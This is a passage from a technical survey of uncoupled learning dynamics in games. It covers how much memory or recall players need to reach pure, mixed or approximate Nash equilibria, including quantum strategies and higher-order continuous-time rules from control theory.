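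The tags let one player's dissatisfaction spread to the others even when it would not spread through payoffs. Suppose all tags are right but player 3 is not best-replying. He may keep his action and change only his tag, which makes the tag wrong. In the next round, he may keep the wrong tag but switch between his first action and another one. That makes player 2's tag wrong, so player 2 is free to move even if he is best-replying. Player 2 can then make player 1's tag wrong in the same way, and so on round the circle until everyone is moving at random. They may then all jump to an equilibrium with the right tags, after which nobody moves.

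For the lower bound, suppose a player has fewer than 2mᵢ states. He needs at least one lasting state for each action, so some action has only one. As in the two-player argument, he must stay in that state whenever the action is a best reply. Consider a game with four players, each choosing heads or tails. Players 2, 3 and 4 each get 1 for playing the same action as at least one of the other two, and 0 otherwise. If these three players each have fewer than four states, each has an action with only one lasting state. There are only two actions, so this action is the same for at least two of them. Suppose it is heads for players 3 and 4.

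Changing the other players' payoffs while keeping those of players 3 and 4 creates a trap like the four-player one in the last section. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies when players 3 and 4 both show heads, and in every pure equilibrium players 3 and 4 both show tails. If players 3 and 4 enter their single heads states together, they stay there forever. Babichenko extends the example to larger games and concludes that the players cannot always succeed if all of them, or all but one, have fewer than 2mᵢ states. The paper's summary of results states a bound for three or more players, but the proof covers only four or more.

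Machines with less randomness need more states. In the table, n is the number of players and m is the largest number of actions any player has.

| Machine | Two players | Three or more players | 3-by-3 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes of state | m₁ and m₂ + 1 | 2mᵢ | 3 and 4 |
| Random actions, but deterministic changes of state | mᵢ + 2 | 2mᵢ + 3 | 5 and 5 |
| No randomness | 4mᵢ plus a constant | Of the order of m + n log n | 13 and 12 |

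A player whose changes of state are deterministic can still move between states at random by letting his randomly chosen action determine his next state. This takes only two or three more states. The figures of 13 and 12 states for a 3-by-3 game come from a separate two-player construction, which Babichenko mentions without details. It needs 5m₁ + m₂ − 5 states for one player and 5m₂ + 2m₁ − 9 for the other. In general, the deterministic rule of Jaggard and colleagues has to distinguish all 729 possible records of three rounds in a game of that size.

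Babichenko builds deterministic machines for any number of players. Each player's machine is built from a circle of regions, and each region stands for one of his actions. The number of regions is a prime larger than his number of actions, a different one for each player, and the surplus regions repeat his last action. If all the players keep moving to their next regions at the same time, they eventually visit every combination of actions, because the sizes of their circles have no common factor.

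The difficulty is getting all the players to move on together. When a player enters a region, he notes whether the next player is using the first action on his list or another one. He stays as long as his own action is a best reply and the next player does not switch between the first action and the others. Otherwise he makes such a switch himself, which the player before him notices, so the signal that someone has failed passes round the circle. Players who have received the signal play their first action while they wait. When everyone is playing his first action, they all know that the candidate has failed and move on in the same round. Each region takes four states, apart from a few extra ones for the start and for the first action.

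These machines depend on their starting states, because players who were out of step would not notice. Under the 3-recall rule, everyone sees the same record, so the players are always in step. The machines with random changes of state don't need a particular start either, because they can reach an equilibrium from any combination of states. The lower bounds also apply to deterministic machines, which are a special case of random ones, but Babichenko does not show that the deterministic figures are the smallest possible.

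### Memory when strategies are quantum states

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong asked in November 2026 how much memory players need when their strategies are quantum states. In each round, Alice receives a physical copy of her opponent Bob's current state and updates her own by some physical operation. In the simplest case, each strategy is a qubit, whose possible states correspond to the points of a ball, with the pure states on the surface.

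In their games, Bob has a dominant strategy, a pure state called the target. Alice's only best reply is the target's mirror image in a fixed plane through the centre of the ball. In an ordinary game of this kind, Alice would see Bob's action and best-reply in the next round, with no memory. But under quantum mechanics, no device can turn an unknown state into its mirror image. Alice's payoff function is the same whatever the target is, so under an uncoupled rule she performs the same operation in all the games.

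If Alice has no memory, four possible target equilibria are enough to defeat her. Three of them lie in the mirror plane, so each is its own mirror image, and the fourth lies outside it. If all four are rest points, Alice's only possible operation is to discard Bob's copy and keep her own state, so her strategy never moves from where it starts. In Jordan's game, player 1 had to stand still along a line segment for a similar reason, but here four rest points determine Alice's operation everywhere.

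The proof uses the fact that a pure state cannot be correlated with anything outside it. At each equilibrium, Alice's operation must produce a pure state, so everything it takes from Bob's copy must end up in the part she discards. By comparing the four cases, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong show that the discarded part contains a complete copy of Bob's state and that Alice's new state contains no information about it. The fourth target is essential because, if all the targets lay in the mirror plane, Alice could copy Bob's state and they would reach equilibrium within two rounds.

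A small classical memory removes the obstacle for any finite list of L targets. Alice stores the number of the target she believes Bob is playing, which takes O(log L) bits. In each round, she tests her guess by measuring Bob's new copy. The test never rejects a correct guess, and it rejects a wrong one with probability at least δ, where δ > 0 depends on the list. If it rejects her guess, she goes to the next target on the list. In either case, she then prepares the mirror image of her current guess, which she can do because she has a full description of every target.

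Once Bob is playing his target, Alice needs at most (L − 1)/δ further rounds on average to identify it. With the four targets above, δ is 1/2, so two bits of memory and at most six further rounds on average are enough. Alice searches and tests, as in the classical rules. The drawback is that she may start at the right strategy and leave it because her stored guess is wrong.

If Bob's target can be any pure state of a qubit, no finite memory is enough, whether it is classical or quantum. A classical machine with a fixed strategy for each state fails simply because it has too few strategies. But the state of even a small quantum memory can vary continuously, so the proof has to work differently. It compares two rates:

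- If Bob always plays the same state, Alice applies the same linear map to her memory and strategy in every round. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong show that if her error tends to zero under these conditions, it must do so exponentially fast.
- Any device that receives N copies of an unknown pure state and tries to produce its mirror image has an average error of at least 1/(N + 2). With 98 copies, this is 1 per cent, and with 998 copies it is still 0.1 per cent.

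If Alice succeeded against every target, one could use her rule to build a device whose error shrinks exponentially in the number of copies, which the second fact rules out. So for any rule with finite memory, there is a target against which her strategy does not converge to the best reply, even if Bob plays that target in every round. This result concerns exact convergence, and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong leave open whether finite memory is enough for approximate equilibria.

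## Mixed equilibria: recalling recent play versus keeping a memory

In a game without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, players can only aim for a mixed one. Reaching one is harder because players see one another's actions but not the probabilities used to choose them. A player can learn almost nothing from a single round about whether his opponent shows heads half the time or two-thirds of the time.

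The two-round rule cannot make this distinction, because it depends only on whether each player's action is a best reply to the actions the others have just played. In matching pennies, at least one player is never best replying, so play never settles, and by symmetry both players show heads half the time in the long run. In the altered game from earlier, the second player gets 3 for showing heads against tails. The best replies to definite actions are unchanged, so the players behave as before and the first player still shows heads half the time. But equilibrium now requires the first player to show heads with probability 2/3. When he shows heads only half the time, the second player expects 1 from heads and 0 from tails, and so should always show heads. The players have to measure frequencies to tell the two games apart.

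### Reading frequencies off a block

Proposition 4 of the 2006 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell replaces the single repeated round with a repeated block of K rounds. Players recall the last 2K rounds and treat the frequencies within a block as if they were mixed actions. Before each round, a player follows these instructions:

- If the last 2K rounds consist of the same block played twice, and his own frequencies in it are a near-best reply to the others' frequencies, he plays the action he played K rounds ago. This continues the block.
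- In every other case, he picks one of his actions at random, all with equal probability.

The two-round rule is the special case in which K is 1 and the best reply has to be exact.

K must be large enough for some block to pass the test in every game. It is enough that changing every probability by at most 1/K changes no expected payoff by more than ε. Hart and Mas-Colell note that K = M(|A₁| + … + |A_N|)/ε satisfies this condition, where no payoff exceeds M in absolute value and |Aᵢ| is the number of player i's actions. If the probabilities of any equilibrium are rounded to multiples of 1/K, a player's own payoff falls by at most ε and the most he could get by deviating rises by at most ε, so he can gain at most 2ε. The rounded profile is therefore a 2ε-equilibrium, and the players can reproduce its frequencies exactly in K rounds.

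For matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, M is 1 and there are four actions in all. With ε = 0.1, this gives K = 40, so players recall 80 rounds, which can have 4⁸⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, different histories. The rule gives a 0.2-equilibrium. A block of two rounds would be enough to reproduce the probabilities of 1/2 in matching pennies alone, but the same rule has to work in every two-by-two game with payoffs between −1 and 1, and a player does not know which of these games he is playing.

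Play settles for the same reason as under the two-round rule, except that blocks replace single rounds. The players keep repeating a block that passes everyone's test, and from any other record they can reach such a repetition by chance.

In matching pennies, a block passes if each player shows heads between 16 and 24 times out of 40, except for a few combinations of these counts. About 63 per cent of random blocks pass, so the players are mainly waiting for a block to repeat exactly.

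### Right frequencies, wrong play

Proposition 4 guarantees only that each player's own frequencies converge to an ε-equilibrium. The players may therefore settle on the alternation between (heads, heads) and (tails, tails) described earlier, in which both pass the test but the first player wins every round. The second player's losses do not affect his behaviour, because the test compares his frequencies with the first player's and does not check which actions coincided.

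Such an extreme block is unlikely, but smaller errors are normal. The players settle on what is essentially a random block that passes the test, and its error then lasts forever. In a random block of 40 rounds, the average payoff typically differs from zero by about 0.16.

In a three-player game, two players can hurt the third by choosing the same action, if she cannot predict which. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a three-player version of matching pennies in which the third player loses 1 if all three actions match and otherwise gets 0. If the other two randomise evenly and independently, she loses 1/4 per round on average. If each still plays each side half the time but they always match each other, her average loss rises to 1/2.

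Theorem 5 fixes this defect with small random delays, an idea Hart and Mas-Colell credit to Benjy Weiss. Each player occasionally and independently repeats his last action instead of moving on to the next one in his block, then resumes the block one round late. If the two players are alternating between (heads, heads) and (tails, tails) and the first inserts a delay, they start alternating between (heads, tails) and (tails, heads), and the second player wins every round until someone inserts another delay. In the long run the players spend half their time in each pattern, so all four combinations occur equally often.

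The players must be able to recognise the block despite the delays, since they have no record apart from the recent actions. Two repetitions are not enough. Take a block of three rounds, and suppose a player's last six actions were

H T T H H T.

If the second of the two successive T's is a delay, the block is H T H, with heads two-thirds of the time. If the second of the two successive H's is a delay, the block is H T T, with heads one-third of the time. The six actions don't show which reading is right. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that with three repetitions and at most one delay, the block is always unambiguous if K is greater than 2.

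Players therefore recall 3K rounds and examine each player's actions separately. A player checks whether each player's record consists of three copies of a block with at most one delay, and whether his own block frequencies are a near-best reply to the others'. If either condition fails, he picks an action at random. If both hold and his own record contains a delay, he continues his block. If it contains no delay, he tosses a coin to decide whether to continue or insert one.

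This requires a longer recall and more tolerance. A delay slightly distorts the frequencies, so the test has to accept 4ε-equilibria, and Hart and Mas-Colell guarantee a 6ε-equilibrium. For a 0.2-equilibrium in two-by-two games with payoffs up to 1, ε has to be 1/30. Then K is 120 and players recall 360 rounds, compared with 80 before.

The joint frequencies now converge to those of an approximate equilibrium. The players could achieve this alone without coin tosses, by using long blocks that mix the combinations in the right proportions, as the four-step cycle did. But the random delays also eventually make the players' positions in their blocks independent. An observer who stops watching once the players have settled should therefore assign probabilities close to the equilibrium ones to their actions at a distant date.

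An observer who keeps watching can still predict almost every move. When K is 120, a player whose block alternates heads and tails inserts a delay about once every 361 rounds, and his next action is certain in about 359 of those rounds. His behaviour probabilities are therefore nearly always 0 or 1, as in the four-step cycle.

### Why no finite recall is enough

Theorem 6 shows that no uncoupled, stationary rule with finite recall avoids this defect. For small enough ε, no such rule makes the behaviour probabilities converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium in every game. The proof needs only two games, matching pennies and a variant of it. The first player wants to match and has the same payoffs in both. In the variant, the second player gets 1 for heads and −1 for tails whatever the first player does, so the only equilibrium is (heads, heads).

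Take ε = 0.1, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second players show heads. In matching pennies, the first player can gain |2q − 1| − (2p − 1)(2q − 1) by switching to a best reply, and the second can gain |2p − 1| + (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Neither gain may exceed 0.1. Adding them gives |2p − 1| + |2q − 1| ≤ 0.2, so p and q both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In the second game, the second player can gain 2(1 − q), so q is at least 0.95. The first player then earns at least 1.8 more from heads than from tails, so p must be at least 0.94.

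Now suppose some rule with R-recall guaranteed convergence in both games.

1. In matching pennies, both players eventually show heads with a probability of roughly 0.4 or more in every round. The chance that they play (heads, heads) R times in a row therefore never fades away, and such runs occur infinitely often with probability one.
2. After each of these runs, the first player's record is the same. Since his rule is stationary and has R-recall, he shows heads with the same probability π every time. His behaviour probabilities converge, so π must be their limit and lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
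3. In the second game, both players eventually show heads with a probability of at least about 0.94, so runs of R rounds of (heads, heads) occur infinitely often there too. After each of them the first player again shows heads with probability π, because he has the same payoffs and the same record. This time π must be at least 0.94.

No number meets both requirements, so the rule cannot exist. The same pair of games rules out every ε up to 1/4, whatever the length of R. With 80 rounds of recall, a run of (heads, heads) fills the whole record only about once in 10⁴⁸ rounds in matching pennies, but it keeps recurring, and almost sure convergence requires the player's errors to stop eventually. Players could still make such rare errors under a standard that requires them to be near equilibrium only most of the time.

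Talebi's table of possible and impossible results lists as open whether finite recall could be enough for generic games. The proof above answers this question, at least for games that are generic in the sense used here. In both games, each player has a unique best reply to each definite action, and the argument still works if all the payoffs change slightly.

Finite recall fails at mixed equilibria because random play eventually overwrites the evidence that the players have reached one. At a pure equilibrium, the players' actions reproduce the pattern that led them to stay, and the same is true of a repeated block. But a player who randomises at a mixed equilibrium will sooner or later produce every possible record, including one that looks like the equilibrium of a different game. To stay at the equilibrium then, he would have to know that he had already finished searching, which he cannot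 learn from the last R rounds.

Foster and Young replied that the impossibility "hinges crucially" on the choice of state variable, that is, on what counts as the state of the process, and on a demanding notion of convergence. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, explains the first point with rules under which a player draws a mixed action at random and keeps it until a test gives him reason to drop it. His behaviour then depends on the result of an earlier draw, which the last few actions do not reveal. Even if he examines only a fixed number of rounds in each test, he carries a private memory of that draw from one test to the next.

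### Freezing the record

Theorem 7 shows that behaviour probabilities can converge if players keep a memory instead of only recalling recent play. For every ε and every bound on payoffs, there is an uncoupled rule with finite memory under which these probabilities converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium in every game within the bound. The players search for a block as before, but they stop updating their records once the block has passed everyone's test.

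A record now holds 2K + 1 rounds, and the players start with one that is not periodic. While they search, they follow three instructions:

- If the last 2K rounds consist of a block played twice and a player passes the test, he continues the block.
- If they consist of a block played twice and he fails the test, he picks at random among the actions that do not continue the block.
- If they do not consist of a block played twice, he picks at random among all his actions.

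When all 2K + 1 rounds fit the repetition, the search ends. Each player then keeps his record unchanged and, in every round, picks an action at random, with each action's probability equal to its frequency in his block.

The extra round lets the players learn that everyone has passed. Each player checks only his own payoffs, but anyone who fails must break the repetition, and everyone sees this. If the repetition continues, they all know that the block is a 2ε-equilibrium, and they freeze their records in the same round. Under the earlier rules, a player who failed could continue the pattern by accident, but this did no lasting harm because the players repeated the test in the next round. Here such an accident could permanently freeze their records on a bad block, so the rule has to forbid it.

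For matching pennies with K = 40, suppose the accepted block has 21 heads for the first player and 18 for the second. From then on, they show heads with probabilities 0.525 and 0.45 in every round, independently of each other. The first player could gain 0.105 by always showing tails, and the second could gain 0.045 by doing the same, both well below the permitted 0.2. Nobody can use past play to predict a player's next action better than these probabilities allow, so the joint frequencies also converge, and no delays are needed.

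The first player's memory now lets him act differently in the two games from the last proof, even though his payoffs and the last 80 rounds, all (heads, heads), are the same in both. In matching pennies, he still shows heads with probability 0.525, because those rounds are not in his record. In the second game, he has frozen a block with at least 35 heads out of 40, so he shows heads with probability at least 0.875.

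The machine needs 4⁸¹ states, about 5.8 × 10⁴⁸, which is only four times the 4⁸⁰ possible records under Proposition 4. The player's ability to decide when to stop recording matters more than this extra capacity. Almost all of the states are used for the search. Once it is over, he needs to remember only the number of heads in his own block, which has 41 possible values.

A player who freezes his record never tests it again, whereas players under the finite-recall rules retest their block in every round and resume the search whenever it fails. He would keep playing the old probabilities even if his opponent were replaced by a player with different payoffs. If he started with a periodic record that did not correspond to an equilibrium, he would never correct it. Unlike the deterministic 3-recall rule for pure equilibria, this rule therefore cannot recover from every starting state.

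Finite memory can also work without a permanent stop. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) construct an uncoupled finite-memory rule that uses forecasts of play to keep players at approximate equilibria in almost all rounds.

### Why the equilibria are only approximate

A player whose block has 40 rounds can use only probabilities that are multiples of 1/40. In the altered game, the first player's equilibrium probability is 2/3, and the nearest he can get is 27/40. Blocks of 120 rounds would allow exactly 2/3, but with some other payoffs for his opponent he would need a probability such as 1/√2, which no finite block can reproduce. The same limit applies to every stationary rule with finite memory.

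To approach an exact equilibrium, players have to keep refining their search. In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi have players judge each mixed action over longer and longer periods and tolerate smaller and smaller gains from deviating. The behaviour probabilities then converge almost surely to an exact equilibrium in almost every game. For all games, Germano and Lugosi obtain convergence to an ε-equilibrium.

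The table lists what each kind of convergence requires of uncoupled rules. All rows except the last concern stationary rules.

| Kind of convergence | What suffices | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Play settles on a pure equilibrium, if there is one | Random search with recall of two rounds | Recall of one round |
| Each player's frequencies approach an ε-equilibrium | Recall of 2K rounds and a repeated block | The two-round rule |
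| Joint frequencies approach an ε-equilibrium | Recall of 3K rounds and random delays | A repeated block without delays, in general |
| Behaviour probabilities approach an ε-equilibrium | Finite memory, with a record that players can freeze | Any finite recall, if ε is small |
| Behaviour probabilities approach an exact equilibrium | Unbounded memory and a rule that changes with the date, in almost all games | Any stationary rule with finite memory |

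### Which equilibrium the search finds

When a game has several equilibria, the one the players find depends on chance, but the search strongly favours equilibria in which players mix more evenly, because more blocks have those frequencies. A player with r actions can arrange a block of K rounds in which he plays them k₁, …, k_r times in K!/(k₁!⋯k_r!) ways. With 40 rounds and two actions, there is one way to play heads every time and about 138 billion ways to play it 20 times. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that, for long blocks, one can compare equilibria by their entropy, a measure of how random they are.

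This preference does not depend on payoffs. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and both get 1 if the sides match and −1 if they do not. There are two pure equilibria, in which each player gets 1 in every round, and a mixed one, in which both show heads half the time and get 0 on average. With K = 40 and a tolerance of 0.2, about 65 per cent of all blocks pass the test close to the mixed equilibrium, while about one in a trillion passes close to a pure one. The odds are therefore about 700 billion to one that players who use the finite-memory rule will settle near the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both.

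The bias arises because the players search with equal probabilities for all actions. If they favoured heads while searching, they would be more likely to find blocks with many heads and so to reach the pure equilibrium at heads. They cannot know in general which bias would help, since that depends on everyone's payoffs. Talebi describes regret-based rules as blind in another way, with all approximate mixed equilibria equally likely. Players using such rules can draw a whole mixed action at once, in which case an even mixture gains no advantage from the number of ways to arrange it.

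## Continuous-time rules with extra internal variables

The players in the 2003 theorem have no memory beyond the current mixed actions. Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, gave players a small additional memory. These players still choose best replies or move in the direction that raises their payoffs, but they respond to a forecast of the others' play as well as to their current play. The rule is uncoupled, and it converged in simulations of Shapley's game and Jordan's game.

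### Responding to a forecast

Toonsi and Shamma later wrote the forecast in terms of a player's own payoffs. Let pᵢ list what each of player i's actions would currently earn on average. The player keeps a second list, zᵢ, which follows pᵢ with a delay, and he acts as if his payoffs were p̂ᵢ:

żᵢ = λ(pᵢ − zᵢ)

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ + γλ(pᵢ − zᵢ)

If a payoff rises steadily, zᵢ lags behind it, and λ times the gap approaches the rate of increase. So λ(pᵢ − zᵢ) estimates the derivative of pᵢ, and p̂ᵢ estimates the payoffs γ units of time from now. A larger λ makes the estimate respond faster. When payoffs are constant, the gap closes and the correction vanishes, so every equilibrium is still a rest point. In discrete steps, the simplest version adds the latest change in payoffs to the current payoffs, so the player has to remember only the previous list of payoffs.

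In Jordan's game, three players in a circle each want to mismatch the next. Let uᵢ be the amount by which player i's probability of heads exceeds 1/2. Under gradient play without a forecast, the players follow

u̇₁ = −u₂, u̇₂ = −u₃, u̇₃ = −u₁,

with eigenvalues −1 and 1/2 ± 0.866i, so they spiral outwards. Now suppose each player knows the exact derivative and responds to u + γu̇ instead of u. A displacement y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ then follows ẏ = μ(y + γẏ), which gives

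ẏ = [μ/(1 − γμ)]·y.

The real part of the new eigenvalue is (Re μ − γ|μ|²)/|1 − γμ|². In Jordan's game |μ| = 1, so the two complex eigenvalues get negative real parts as soon as γ exceeds 1/2. With an estimated derivative there are six eigenvalues, because each player has an extra variable:

| Rule | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| No forecast | −1, 0.5 ± 0.87i |
| Exact derivative, γ = 1 | −0.5, −0.5 ± 0.87i |
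| Estimated derivative, γ = 1, λ = 10 | −0.49, −0.62 ± 0.85i, −20.5, −3.88 ± 8.67i |

With the exact derivative, the players' distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 38 with each full turn of the spiral, instead of growing by that factor.

The 2003 proof is correct but does not apply once players use the forecast. The diagonal entries for the three mixed actions are still zero, but each zᵢ adds −λ to the trace, which is now −30. Player 1 also no longer has to stay still whenever player 2 is at 1/2. If player 2 passes through 1/2 on his way towards heads, z₁ still reflects his earlier position, so player 1 is already moving towards tails.

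One player can stabilise Jordan's game alone. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* simulates a case in which player 1 looks ahead with λ = 50 and γ = 5, the other two use ordinary gradient play, and all three converge. Player 1 needs two internal variables for this. With only the forecast above, the eigenvalues would be the roots of s⁴ + λs³ + (1 + γλ)s + λ. It has no s² term, so its roots cannot all have negative real parts. Player 1 therefore first subtracts a running average from his payoffs, then applies the forecast to the result.

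### A rule for every mixed equilibrium

Toonsi and Shamma asked how far such rules can go. They allow each player any number of internal variables and any linear way of updating them. If pᵢ now stands for the payoff differences between player i's actions, his variables vᵢ and ξᵢ follow

v̇ᵢ = pᵢ − vᵢ

ξ̇ᵢ = Eᵢξᵢ + Fᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ)

and he adds the correction Gᵢξᵢ + Hᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ) to his payoffs before applying an ordinary rule such as the replicator dynamic. The first equation is a washout filter, which removes any constant part of the payoffs. The matrices Eᵢ, Fᵢ, Gᵢ and Hᵢ define the rule.

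Choosing these matrices is a problem in decentralised control, where several controllers steer one system, each with its own sensor and its own way of acting on the system. Here the system is the game together with the players' ordinary rules. Each player is a controller who observes only his own payoffs, as uncoupledness requires, and acts by correcting them.

A known test determines whether controllers can stabilise a system under this restriction. For every split of the controllers into two groups, it checks, roughly, whether there is a growing disturbance that one group cannot counteract and the other cannot detect. Toonsi and Shamma prove that a game passes the test at any completely mixed equilibrium, meaning one where every player uses all his actions, if the matrix that describes how payoff differences respond to small changes in the mixed actions is invertible. Invertibility makes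 the equilibrium isolated, and it holds in almost all games.

They then prove that for any such equilibrium of any finite game, there is a higher-order uncoupled rule under which players who start close enough converge to it exponentially fast. The earlier paper had proved this for gradient play in games where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player interactions. The newer proof also covers the replicator dynamic and groups in which some players use gradient play and others use the replicator dynamic.

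The rule may differ from game to game, but it does not simply encode the players' equilibrium probabilities, because it responds only to payoffs and must be at rest at the equilibria of every game. It also keeps working when all payoffs change slightly and the equilibrium moves, so one rule with extra variables achieves local exponential convergence throughout some neighbourhood of Jordan's game. The 2003 theorem shows that this is impossible without the extra variables.

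The theorem gives players no method for finding the matrices. Choosing them requires knowing how all the players' payoffs interact near the equilibrium. The 2023 paper states that its rules are neither a description of how people learn nor a recommended way to compute equilibria.

### No rule for every game

Multiplying player 1's payoffs in Jordan's game by a positive constant m makes player 1 react m times as strongly, and this change can stop any linear rule of this type from converging. The forecast rule with γ = 1 and λ = 10 converges only if m is between about 0.13 and 4.5. It fails for smaller m because the players spiral so slowly that looking one unit of time ahead is not enough, and for larger m because payoffs change faster than the estimate can follow. With the different parameters used in a numerical example in the 2023 paper, the range is about 0.11 to 3.

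The proof that every such linear rule has these limits starts from m = 0, where player 1 ignores the others. This breaks the circle, and at least three eigenvalues are zero. When m rises above zero, either some eigenvalue stays at zero or several move away from it in evenly spaced directions in the complex plane. If three move, their directions are 120 degrees apart, so at least one eigenvalue gets a positive real part.

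This failure depends on players not knowing their own payoff functions. A player who knew his could divide all his payoffs by their range before using them, and the constant would no longer matter. Toonsi and Shamma therefore construct a different pair of games in which no payoff-based rule of this kind, linear or not, can learn the completely mixed equilibrium of both. The simplest version has four players who each show heads or tails:

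| Player | Wants to | In the cycle game | In the pairs game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | player 2 | player 4 |
| 2 | match | player 3 | player 3 |
| 3 | match | player 4 | player 2 |
| 4 | mismatch | player 1 | player 1 |

In both games, it is an equilibrium for everyone to show heads with probability 1/2. Suppose the players use the same smooth rule, with any number of internal variables, in both games.

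1. As in the 2003 proof, each player must stand still at the equilibria of all nearby games. His velocity therefore does not depend on his own mixed action to first order, and the corresponding diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero in both games.
2. Player 1 responds to player 4 in the pairs game exactly as he responds to player 2 in the cycle game, and player 3 responds to player 2 as he responded to player 4. Their internal variables do the same. Swapping the columns for players 2 and 4 therefore turns one Jacobian into the other.
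3. Swapping two columns reverses the sign of the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues.
4. If all eigenvalues have negative real parts, each complex pair contributes a positive factor to the product and each real eigenvalue a negative one. The sign of the determinant then depends only on the number of eigenvalues, which is the same in both games.

So at most one of the two equilibria can be exponentially stable. The forecast rule with γ = 1 and λ = 10 is stable in the cycle game, but in the pairs game it has an eigenvalue of 3.7. The argument works for any even number of actions per player, because the swap then exchanges an odd number of pairs of columns.

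The theorem leaves two possibilities open. The first is that extra variables might produce a universal rule for players who know their own payoff functions. Players 1 and 3 have different payoff functions in the two games, because their payoffs depend on different opponents. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of uncoupledness, they could therefore behave differently in the two games, but Toonsi and Shamma's players cannot, because they respond only to the payoffs they receive.

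Second, a rule that cannot learn the completely mixed equilibrium may still reach another one. In the pairs game, players 2 and 3 want to match each other, so they could both settle on heads while players 1 and 4 play matching pennies. Every two-action version has such an alternative, because the cycle game has a pure equilibrium if an even number of players want to mismatch, and one of the two pairs has one if the number is odd.

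### Components that run away

In a coin-matching game, two players each get 1 if their coins match and 0 if they do not. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which both show heads with probability 1/2. Toonsi and Shamma prove that players can learn this equilibrium only if at least one of them uses an internally unstable component, meaning internal variables that can grow without limit even when payoffs are constant.

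They use a general theorem from control theory, but gradient play allows a direct argument. Suppose both displacements grow like e^(st), and let Gᵢ(s) be the factor by which player i's correction amplifies a payoff signal that grows at this rate. Then su₁ = G₁(s)u₂ and su₂ = G₂(s)u₁, so

s² = G₁(s)G₂(s).

If the components are internally stable, both factors are continuous for s ≥ 0 and stay bounded as s grows. They equal 1 at s = 0, because the correction vanishes for constant payoffs. The left side is therefore smaller than the right at s = 0 and larger for large s, so the two sides are equal at some positive s. A displacement that grows at that rate carries the players away from equilibrium.

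This argument would not apply to players who knew the exact derivative. Their factor is 1 + γs, which has no upper bound, and for γ = 2 the eigenvalues would be −1 and −1/3. Shamma and Arslan found that convergence is always achievable with exact derivatives. For approximate derivatives they obtained only a condition for local convergence, and in the matching game no finite λ is large enough.

An unstable component can make a rule lose the asymptotic best-response property, which Toonsi and Shamma propose a reasonable rule should have. The property requires that if the payoffs to a player's actions converge to constants, his average payoff approaches the best available. The replicator dynamic and gradient play have this property, and adding internally stable components preserves it.

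In one of their examples, two players learn the mixed equilibrium of the matching game. The first player's internal variable follows ż = z − p, where p is the advantage of heads over tails, and he adds a correction of −20(p − z) to p. If p is constant and z starts at zero, p − z equals p·e^t. He therefore acts as if the advantage of heads were p(1 − 20e^t), which has the wrong sign from the start and grows without limit. Against an opponent who always shows heads, he would end up always showing tails.

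Internally stable components are enough for other kinds of game. Added to gradient play, they can stabilise any isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, or of a network of such games. Under gradient play alone, the players circle these equilibria and all the eigenvalues are imaginary, so none is a positive real number. Jordan's game has no positive real eigenvalue either.

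Some equilibria of coordination games also qualify. Toonsi and Shamma give a three-action example with seven equilibria, in which gradient play at the completely mixed one has eigenvalues ±1.172 ± 0.201i. The forecast rule can learn this equilibrium, but even if λ is very large, γ has to lie between about 0.83 and 0.85, and they note that players have to start fairly close to the equilibrium. The game's three strict equilibria also remain locally stable with internally stable components, so the starting point determines where play ends up.

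*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) extends this obstacle to large populations, where the state is the share of people using each action. No internally stable linear filter added to the replicator dynamic can stabilise a completely mixed equilibrium at which the ordinary dynamic has a positive real eigenvalue. The proof compares a polynomial's sign at zero and at large values, much like the argument above.

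They also clarify when one rule can serve a whole class of games. In a contractive game, actions that gain users tend to lose payoff relative to those that lose users. Earlier work by the same three researchers had shown that any strictly passive filter stabilises isolated completely mixed equilibria in all contractive games. A filter is passive if, when its input oscillates at any frequency, the part of its output in step with the input never has the opposite sign. They now show that every filter that is not passive fails in some contractive game, even one with a single equilibrium. Extra memory can therefore do harm. In their example, the ordinary replicator dynamic would slowly spiral inwards, but the filter makes it spiral outwards.

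Players can avoid the obstacle by giving up exact equilibrium. Abdelraouf and colleagues consider a rule that gradually forgets past payoffs:

ż = −az + kp,

where each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score in z. For any smooth game, some choice of a and k makes at least one rest point locally stable. This rest point is an ε-equilibrium with ε = (a/k)·ln n, where n is the number of actions. A good approximation requires a large k/a, but the proof guarantees stability only when k/a is small. The players may therefore have to accept a poor approximation.

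### Players who see only the payoffs they receive

So far, each player has known what each of his actions would earn on average. Toonsi and Shamma also study completely uncoupled players, who choose one action per round and see only the payoff it brings (the "bandit setting" in machine learning).

To use the same rules, a player needs to estimate the payoffs to the actions he did not choose. He divides the payoff he received by the probability of the action he chose, and records zero for every other action. If he shows heads with probability 1/4 and earns 1, he records 4 for heads and 0 for tails. Over many rounds, he records 4 for heads about a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so his estimate averages 1, the actual payoff. He also keeps the probability of every action above a small minimum, because he cannot learn about an action he never tries.

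Each estimate is very noisy, so the player adjusts his mixed action and internal variables in steps that shrink like 1/t. The noise then averages out, and the path gets closer to that of the continuous-time rule. Toonsi and Shamma conclude that for every equilibrium covered by their main theorem, some rule of this kind makes the players' mixed actions converge to that equilibrium with positive probability.

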